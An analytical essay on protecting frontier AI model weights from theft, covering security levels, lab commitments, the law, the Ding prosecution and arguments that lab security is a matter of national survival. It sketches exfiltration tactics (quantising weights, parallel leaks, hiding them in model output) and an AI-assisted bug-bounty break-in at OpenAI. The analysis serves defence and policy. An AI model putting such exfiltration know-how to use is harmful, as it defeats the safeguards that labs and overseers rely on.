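| 1 MB per second | About 12 days |
| 125 MB per second (a full one-gigabit connection) | Just over 2 hours |

A thief can shorten these times. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model somewhat worse but halves the time, and ten separate leaks at the same speed cut it to a tenth. Because the cap can only slow copying, the lab also needs monitoring. The cap can stretch a theft from an afternoon to several months, which gives the lab time to catch it and may leave the thief with an outdated model.

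The limit also has to be high enough to let customers' answers through. Models produce text in tokens, word fragments that average about four bytes in English. A service that produces a million tokens per second therefore sends out about 4 MB of text per second, and an intruder who could disguise the weights as answers could send a terabyte through it in about three days. A single server that produces 5,000 tokens per second needs only 20 kB per second, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 19 months. So limits on individual servers can be much tighter than a limit at the lab's main internet connection, though the lab also has to watch for many servers leaking at once.

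Anthropic has used such bandwidth limits since May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, a step on the company's own scale). Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a list of the only programs staff computers may run. The company presented most of these controls as established practice elsewhere, but it considered the bandwidth limits more specific to protecting weights and called its first version of them preliminary.

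### What the labs had reached by December 2026

ASL-3 was designed to stop only some attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's list of them: hacktivists, criminals, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The post also argues that the weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them. A lab that rents its servers does depend on other firms' staff and buildings.

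On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard did not require protection against either sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. Publishing the change gave readers a more accurate idea of what the company was promising, but the change also narrowed that promise, and Anthropic could make it without outside approval.

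Anthropic's August 2026 risk report repeated the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, an appendix explicitly excludes both sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, itself included, meets the standard of defending against them. The appendix lists ten controls, among them outbound bandwidth limits, two-person approval, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. A lab has good reason to hide such details from thieves, but without them other readers can't judge how well the controls work.

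Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to become harder. New data centres come from providers whose own security varies, and AI models strengthen attackers faster than defenders improve. As the company checks customers more carefully and makes its service harder to misuse, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has studied both labs' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.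 Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

The objection matters for an exact rating because an outside assessor may miss controls that a lab keeps secret, or trust controls that work badly in practice. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both labs below SL3, rather than at or below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter by attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. The dispute does not extend to SL4, though, because Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that its protections do not cover the more capable state attacks.

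Much of the press coverage named China in the headline, as in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Rosen also used China as her example of a highly capable state, but the ratings would be the same if no country were named. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 report, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do much more about cybersecurity and should be required to. A legislature could require this through ordinary law.

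Anthropic has recommended a higher security standard for the industry than it has committed to meet. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's revised safety policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The industry recommendation names SL4 and extends protection against insiders to a lab's own chief executive. Anthropic's own commitments may be weaker because a lab that adopts SL4 alone takes on a burden that its competitors do not.

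### The break-in at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They disclosed the break-in in September. They started with an ordinary image upload and a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's community forum (Сизов, *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, 2026). They combined two critical flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through these they reached OpenAI's internal code repository (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). The researchers said the break-in took less than 72 hours (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026).

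The team had worked under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. OpenAI paid them $6,500 and said it had fixed the problems. These accounts describe access to code, not weights, so the break-in does not show which level OpenAI meets on RAND's scale. Source code can still reveal training methods and may help an intruder reach the weights.

The break-in also exposes a weakness in the scale. Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, said that anyone could do this with tools costing $200 a month. Three people working for three days on that budget fall near the bottom of RAND's table, well below a criminal syndicate. RAND drew up its classes in 2024, when a small team's own skill limited what it could do in a few days. If AI supplies much of that skill, a lab that has prepared for OC2 attackers may face attacks that once required OC3 attackers.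 The feasibility scores will then need frequent revision, although the classes still won't need to name particular attackers.

OpenAI learned of the flaws because it had given outsiders in any country a legal way to look for them. A lab that treated every foreign intruder as an enemy would probably receive fewer such reports.

### What a company cannot buy

A lab can buy encrypted processors and hire guards and skilled testers, but it cannot buy everything it needs at SL4 and SL5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the clearest description of these other measures in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on the related problem of protecting algorithmic secrets. They describe isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, divided supply chains, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.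 They conclude that organizations may not be able to achieve some of these measures without government involvement.

Intelligence about attackers is one example. A government may know from its own spying that a particular group has found a way into a certain make of network equipment, and no company can lawfully collect everything an intelligence service can. The government does not need an emergency to share this knowledge. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and a company can use it without knowing who the attackers are. An agency could give a lab secret technical warnings in the same form. Knowing who the group is would sometimes help the lab understand what the group wants, but the lab can repair the equipment without knowing.

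Security clearances are harder to keep neutral than encrypted servers because they involve sorting people by their ties to other countries. In the United States, an employer can request a clearance for an employee, but the government investigates the person and makes the decision. The government has access to records that a lab lacks, and it asks about foreign relatives and contacts.

Trusted hardware raises a similar difficulty because confidential computing depends on the processor, and a lab cannot inspect the billions of transistors inside each chip or watch every step of its manufacture. A government can inspect factories, certify suppliers and test samples in specialized laboratories. It can base its rules on what suppliers let inspectors check, or it can ban suppliers from listed countries. The ban is simpler to enforce but does not address compromised factories in other countries.

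Governments already share warnings with banks, vet workers at nuclear power stations and certify equipment, mostly under standing laws, so none of this help is inherently extraordinary. Whether it securitizes a lab depends on the conditions attached, such as whether an employee who fails vetting can appeal.

Public figures for the cost are scarce. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden by its effect on how people work. Their two lowest levels for protecting secrets add little burden, and a lab at the third could probably still operate as a recognizable company. The two highest would probably change how a lab operates, because researchers in separate compartments can no longer discuss their work freely. They expect these levels to cause more friction for secrets than for weights,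 which a lab can lock away in one place. They say a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

If compartments slow research, a lab could need more computing power to compensate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. If compartments slowed this work by a quarter, an assumption chosen only for illustration, the yearly gain would fall to about 2.2-fold. The lab would then need about 30 per cent more computing power to make up for one year's delay. A lab that spends billions of dollars on computing would therefore have a reason to confine the strictest measures to its most dangerous models.

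Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Secure buildings, vetting programmes and verified supply chains take years to set up, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organizations that might need them to start planning now. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is working out how labs could reach the top level before they urgently need it. Governments that prepare early have time to arrange public budgets, contracts and legislation, which they will be under pressure to skip if they wait for a major theft.

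## Security duties under ordinary law

Legislators have already written some of the rules that labs would need. By December 2026, European, Californian and US federal laws all affected how a frontier lab guards its secrets, and a New York law was a few weeks from taking effect. None of these laws names an enemy country. Most let the lab decide how strong an attacker to prepare for, whereas nuclear regulators and bank supervisors make that decision for the companies they oversee.

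### Europe lets the lab pick its attackers

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to give general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the physical infrastructure behind them, "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and it binds American labs that sell in Europe.

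An engineer can learn very little from the word "adequate." The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drew up for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and signatories can rely on it to show how they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

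Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and take account of what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. This wording describes attackers only by their position. It names no country and sets no minimum on RAND's scale, leaving those choices to the lab.

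The Code is more specific about controls. A signatory keeps a register of every device that holds weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into non-persistent memory. It limits how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights and checks who has access at least every six months. It also runs background checks on anyone who might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights, whatever their nationality. A lab may replace a listed control with another that serves the same purpose, but has to justify the change in its report to the AI Office. The lab also explains in that report how far its security matches outside guidance, and the Code cites RAND's 2024 report as an example.

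A lab need not protect a model that is less capable than some model anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption shows that the drafters were worried about what a theft would make possible.

If someone steals weights, the lab has five days from learning of its model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

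Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July, delayed many of the AI Act's other duties but not these powers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The European Commission still describes technical conversations with companies as its "first tool of choice". Before it fines a company, it must tell the company what it has found and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

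RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, contrasts this arrangement with a US executive order of June 2026 that uses a classified threshold to determine which models it covers. Anyone can read the European powers in the statute and argue about whether the AI Office has exceeded them.

But the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted reports only if the national security laws that bind them don't require redactions. This leaves a gap. If the US government classified part of an American lab's defences, the lab could lawfully withhold that part from the AI Office.

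### California and New York want a published plan

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on public disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording covers everyone from an intern to a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't specify which of them the lab must be able to stop.

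The company must also follow its own framework, which gives the law some force but also gives labs a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab promises to withstand organized criminals and does so, while another promises to withstand state hackers and falls slightly short. Only the second lab has broken the law, even though it is better protected.

Developers can redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so readers outside the company may not see enough to judge it. The state's attorney general enforces the law by suing, which lets a lab defend itself before a judge. The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a ceiling that BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, also gives. The European maximum for a lab with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

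According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to an earlier draft cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, a lab has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly for a year without causing death or injury, the lab would have no duty to report the theft under that provision, but the same theft would trigger the five-day reporting deadline in Europe.

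*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) declares in its findings an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that safety will also depend on the developers, so it would be unfair to judge it purely as a security law. Still, it is California's main law in force on the subject, and most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish how they secure their weights, without specifying which country or level of attacker they must defend against. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. As in California, the attorney general can go to court to seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3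 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature first passed had allowed $10 million and $30 million.

Unlike California, New York gives oversight to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. That department has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017, so the office will have colleagues who know how to scrutinise a company's security plan.

### What investors get to hear

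A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must disclose its material risks to buyers. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes the filing, in which the company acknowledges that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and may do so again. Anthropic also warns that it might struggle to insure itself against some breaches and to meet Europe's deadlines for reporting them.

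Securities law requires companies to be candid about security weaknesses that would matter to an investor, but it does not require them to have good security. SEC staff can demand changes to a filing before the shares go on sale, and shareholders can sue if a filing is materially false or incomplete. Once listed, a company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Under a narrow national security exception, the US attorney general can delay that disclosure for limited periods, but only after finding in writing that it would pose a substantial risk.

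A company that lists every conceivable danger in its risk disclosures protects itself from lawsuits without fixing anything. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told Johnson that Anthropic was "not meeting the moment", because it was moving ahead nearly as fast as it could despite all the risks it had flagged.

The filing could matter more to EU regulators than to investors. In it, Anthropic said that it expects foreign governments, among others, to try harder to get access to its newest models. The European Code requires a Security Goal that covers "expected threat actors", so Anthropic will have trouble leaving foreign governments out of its goal. It could reply that seeking access to a model is not the same as stealing its weights, or that it need only stop a government's cheaper operations. Both replies are arguable, and the AI Office could test them with its ordinary powers.

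### The case of Linwei Ding

In addition to these laws regulating labs, US criminal law punishes people who steal trade secrets, and it treats stealing them for a foreign state as a separate crime. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit any foreign government or a body acting for one.

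Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He took no model weights, but secrets like these help a rival train its own models. Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that he had pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, and that this helped him escape detection.

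Meanwhile Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. His lawyers told the jury that he had copied personal notes and was doing what many Silicon Valley founders do before they leave a job. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered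 no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Officials presented the verdict as a matter of national security. Roman Rozhavsky, who led the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". Others spoke of a threat to America's technological edge. The officials named China as an enemy and linked a company's documents to America's standing, although nobody claimed that the country's survival was at stake.

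Judge Vince Chhabria then had to decide whether the evidence supported the espionage charge. He had read the espionage statute broadly in an earlier ruling. According to Courthouse News, he held that intent or knowledge was enough, and that prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft or received any secret. Even so, on 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand.

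Part of the problem was that Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, while the evidence connecting him to the Chinese state came from the following autumn. At a hearing, the judge called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. He concluded that, at most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

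On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed. He had also sought a new trial, arguing that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The judge rejected that claim in June, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

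The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes what remained as a "serious but ordinary" theft case. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep lab security within normal politics. Officials had described the engineer as the instrument of a hostile state, and a judge made them prove it under the usual rules. No one suspended those rules when the proof fell short, and the engineer still went to prison for theft.

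The case gives less reason to think that criminal law can protect a lab. Ding had the files for months before anyone stopped him, and a conviction does not retrieve copied files. An intelligence officer who never enters the United States will not stand trial there. Proving a link to a state may also be hardest when the state is careful. Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine such proof. The ruling was about one man's intentions and is not evidence of how often China's government steals from American companies.

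In October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, including five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions based on their own findings, without a jury, and a foreign company has only narrow grounds to challenge them in court. In this case, at least, prosecutors had already proved the theft in open court.

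### Nuclear plants and the anonymous enemy

State hackers already attack other private industries. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, an attack that Western governments attribute to Russia. In 2016, thieves whom US prosecutors link to North Korea took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Regulators of dangerous or essential industries have had decades to work out what private companies should do about such attackers.

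The oldest solution is the "design basis threat" of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant's guards, fences and computers must be able to defeat. The published regulation describes well-trained people with military skills, "willing to kill or be killed", who may attack in several groups at once with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. They may have help from an insider. Since 2007 the description has included cyberattacks.

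The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret, and only people who need them to protect a plant may see them. The public therefore knows what kind of enemy the plant must be able to defeat and who decided this, but not exactly how large or well armed a force would need to be to overcome the plant's defenses. The description of the enemy draws on intelligence about real groups, but it lists abilities and doesn't name any country or movement.

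People have still been able to challenge the decision even though the numbers are secret. The NRC took public comments on the 2007 rule, and the consumer group Public Citizen sued because the rule left out attacks by aircraft. The court considered that argument and ruled against Public Citizen in 2009. Operators can also contest penalties.

At least every three years, the NRC also tests each plant with a mock attack force that tries to get in and simulate destroying vital equipment. In the 1990s, these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested, many of which had satisfactory paperwork. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the threat that plants must defend against after the industry objected to them. The GAO warned that this gave the appearance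 that the threat was based on what companies thought they could afford to defend against rather than on what terrorists could do.

If a regulator wrote a design basis threat for AI labs, the labs would know more than the regulator about which defences were feasible, and would have a strong incentive to claim that the expensive ones were impossible.

An older nuclear rule limits this approach. In the 1960s an objector argued that a planned nuclear plant in Florida should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The government responded in 1967 with a regulation that excuses operators from designing against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person, and a federal court upheld it the next year. Operators defend against a specified force, and the government remains responsible for defence against enemy states. This division works well for bombers,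 which an air force can intercept, but badly for hackers, who can reach a company's network from abroad without having to get past military defences.

### The power grid and its checklists

Congress gave federal regulators authority over the reliability of the American power grid in 2005. Since 2008, regulators have enforced a set of cybersecurity standards for power companies, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). An industry-wide body called NERC drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back.

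The CIP standards specify controls that a company can adopt without any opinion about who might attack it. Companies classify each control system as high, medium or low impact according to how much of the grid its failure would affect. Higher-impact systems need tighter access restrictions, faster patching and background checks on the people who work with them. Auditors visit companies to check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. A company can contest a penalty before the federal commission and then in a court of appeals.

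Checklists tend to miss threats that nobody anticipated when writing them. The GAO reported in 2019 that the standards did not fully reflect the federal government's own cybersecurity guidance. It also found that regulators had not properly considered a simultaneous attack on many facilities, each too small to fall under the stricter rules. In 2025, after 17 years of ordinary rulemaking, the federal commission approved a standard for monitoring traffic inside utilities' networks, on the assumption that some intruders will get past the perimeter.

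The grid also allows a rough comparison between ordinary rules and emergency powers. In May 2020 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the power system, and the Energy Department later barred some utilities from buying certain Chinese equipment. The next administration suspended the emergency order within hours of taking office, revoked the ban in April 2021, and let the emergency lapse. The CIP standards stayed in force throughout. One episode proves little, but utilities plan over decades, so a lasting rule that was slow to write is more useful to them than a quick one that lasts a year.

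### Banks hire the enemy

European bank supervisors have come closest to testing companies' defenses against state attackers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that supervisors select, mostly large ones, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This requirement builds on TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks published in 2018.

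First, an outside intelligence firm studies who attacks banks of this kind and how, and writes realistic attack scenarios for the bank being tested. Hired hackers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry out those scenarios against the bank's live systems. Only a handful of people inside the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the operation together, the bank draws up a plan to fix what failed, and the supervisor certifies that the test met the requirements.

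A confidential report may well name a real enemy, for example by advising the testers to imitate a particular North Korean group. The name helps determine the testers' methods but has no legal effect, and the next test may imitate someone else. Nobody loses a job or a right of appeal because of the country in the report. The second of the five signs is therefore present in a document that a few dozen people read, but not in the rule that binds the bank.

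Results are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how well European banks do. The Bank of England has run a similar programme, called CBEST, since 2014 and publishes the common findings without naming firms. Year after year, these include carelessly stored passwords, unpatched software and weak monitoring. Testers imitating state hackers often got in through faults that a far weaker attacker could have used. RUSI's commentary raises a related concern about AI, that attention to frontier capabilities distracts from basic work on logins, phishing and suppliers.

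### No rule yet requires SL4

A lab regulator could combine these methods even when there is no emergency. It might publish a general description of an attacker similar to RAND's OC4 class of state hackers, but keep the current list of that attacker's techniques secret. Hired testers could then try to steal a worthless file the same size as the model weights.

Nothing in the European Code, the two state laws, securities law, criminal law or any other law in force requires a lab to reach SL4 or any other level on RAND's scale.

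| Regime | Who defines the attacker | Who tests the defences | Does it cover state-grade attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The lab | The lab, with outside reviewers in some cases | Only those the lab expects |
| California and New York | The lab | Nobody is required to | Only if the lab promises it |
| US nuclear plants | The regulator, partly in secret | Mock attackers under the regulator | Comparable skills, but not enemy states |
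| US power grid | Nobody; the rules list controls | Auditors | Not specified |
| Large EU financial firms | An intelligence firm, under the supervisor's eye | Hired hackers on live systems | Yes, by imitation |

The lack of verification is as large a gap as the lack of a minimum standard. The AI Office can demand documents and examine a model, but neither power lets it send inspectors into an American data centre. The Code calls for independent security reviews only where a lab's own expertise is inadequate, and the lab initially decides whether it is. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. California has no inspectors to check labs' security. When Anthropic disputed the outside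 reviews of its security in December 2026, no public body could settle the dispute.

The present rules have a reasonable defence. No lab has reached SL4, some of what it requires is not commercially available, and a law that demanded it now would either effectively ban frontier models or go unenforced. Legislators will also know more about protecting weights in a few years, and a duty to publish a plan lets them learn before they set a standard.

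This defence justifies delaying a minimum standard better than it justifies having none. Grid regulators gave utilities years to comply with new standards, and the European Code allows labs to phase in controls as their models become more capable. A legislature could require SL3 for today's strongest models and SL4 by a later date, with independent testing at each step and a right for labs to contest the results. For the top level, it would have to revisit the bargain of 1967, because a company can't be expected to hold off a thousand-person state operation alone, and a government would need access to the company's network to do so.

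## The argument that lab security is a matter of national survival

Some writers think governments have no time to close these gaps through legislation. They expect that within a few years AI companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They also expect a hostile state to try to steal it. Because they believe a successful theft could decide which countries remain free, they consider a careless engineer at an AI lab a danger to the nation.

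The best-known version of this case is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays by a former OpenAI researcher that includes a chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes into more detail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and set out what a government-backed project would need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) agrees that superintelligence is a national security matter but recommends that governments respond quite differently. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

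### What each text asks for

| | Controls | Threat | Enemy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Isolated data centres, vetted and monitored staff, encrypted hardware, several approvals to run code, tests by the National Security Agency (NSA) | A rival copies an AI that can do AI research, and the American lead vanishes | China's Communist Party above all, then Russia, Iran and North Korea | Something close to a government project |
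| Harris and Harris | Threat briefings, NSA tests, vetting, new data centres in remote places, checks on suppliers | A rival steals the model and sabotages the original | China's Communist Party | A national project tied to offensive operations |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Protection of weights against outsiders and insiders, tracking of AI chips | Terrorists get a dangerous model, or one state gains dominance or loses control of its AI | Terrorists, rogue states and any state that tries to dominate | Deterrence between rivals and limits on the spread of AI |

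Most of these controls resemble those in RAND's upper security levels, and Aschenbrenner refers readers to RAND's report for the details. As with RAND's levels, naming an enemy has little effect on the engineering, though it does affect how labs vet staff and which remedies these texts propose.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. He argues that China could use it to start its own rapid cycle of AI improving AI, and that the United States would then have to race ahead with no margin for safety. He writes that failure "will be irreversible soon" and that the survival of the free world is at stake. The argument follows Stritzel's grammar of security, including the point of no return.

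Aschenbrenner's main historical example supports a milder conclusion than the one he draws. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. German physicists, who had made a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water instead, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. But this secrecy began as a voluntary decision among scientists, and leading labs have already made a similar one by ceasing to publish their best methods.

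Harris and Harris go further in setting ordinary rules aside. They propose an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people based on new background checks, so that labs could avoid lawsuits for wrongful termination. This would take a legal remedy away from staff. Alongside the proposal, they claim that survival is at stake and name an enemy. They also want safeguards, including protection for whistleblowers, accountability to elected officials and a power to halt development. But they blacked out parts of their published text and offer to explain some of it in private briefings, so the public cannot judge the whole case.

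They also argue that defence alone is not enough, because an attacker could destroy a secure data centre and force the project to move to a less secure one, where the weights would be easier to steal. They conclude that the project must run offensive operations against its rivals from the first day. In a footnote, however, they accept that this reasoning holds only in a race. A country that was not racing could keep a safe copy of the weights and wait if its data centre were destroyed.

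Hendrycks and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect any state that approaches superintelligence to face sabotage, because its rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of the AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they want to keep it stable by making data centres visible to rivals and placing them far from cities. In a post introducing the strategy, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks ranks security against terrorists and insiders (SL3 or SL4) above security against superpowers (SL5), which he calls "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less crucial.

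He also opposes an American "AI Manhattan Project". He argues that rivals could easily find and attack its data centres, and that many researchers at American labs would fail to get a security clearance. The Harrises want to make the American project as hard to attack as possible, but the deterrence Hendrycks describes requires each side to remain vulnerable, so the two plans conflict.

So the full emergency argument belongs to Aschenbrenner and the Harrises. It has three premises and a conclusion:

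1. If a hostile state stole the most advanced AI, the result would be catastrophic.
2. Labs will not protect themselves well enough, because other people would bear much of the harm.
3. Ordinary law is too slow to make them do so.
4. Exceptional state action is therefore justified.

### How bad a theft would be

The first premise is about future models. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not help China much. He expected the danger to come once a model could do the work of AI researchers. That point looks much closer now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter on the subject. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the signatories claimed, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research.

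Aschenbrenner considers protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent than protecting weights. He estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times as much computing, and a four-year lead a hundred times as much. The arithmetic is sound, and the rate is close to the 2.8-fold figure that RAND's researchers cite. But rivals would be four years behind only if they discovered little on their own in that time.

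The evidence is mixed on Aschenbrenner's assumption that China would get stuck without American breakthroughs. Harris and Harris report that the Chinese company DeepSeek found three simple techniques that together improved its efficiency more than tenfold, and then published them. They take this as proof of how valuable such ideas are, but it is also a reason to doubt that tightening security at American labs would keep China years behind.

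The Harrises write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Their public examples include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a stolen Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data, and the case of Linwei Ding, whom a judge later acquitted of espionage. None of these involved model weights. Their claim that states regularly steal weights comes from unnamed lab insiders. The insiders may well be right, since a lab might not notice that its weights had been copied and would have little reason to announce it if it did. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and it is a weak basis for suspending anyone's rights.

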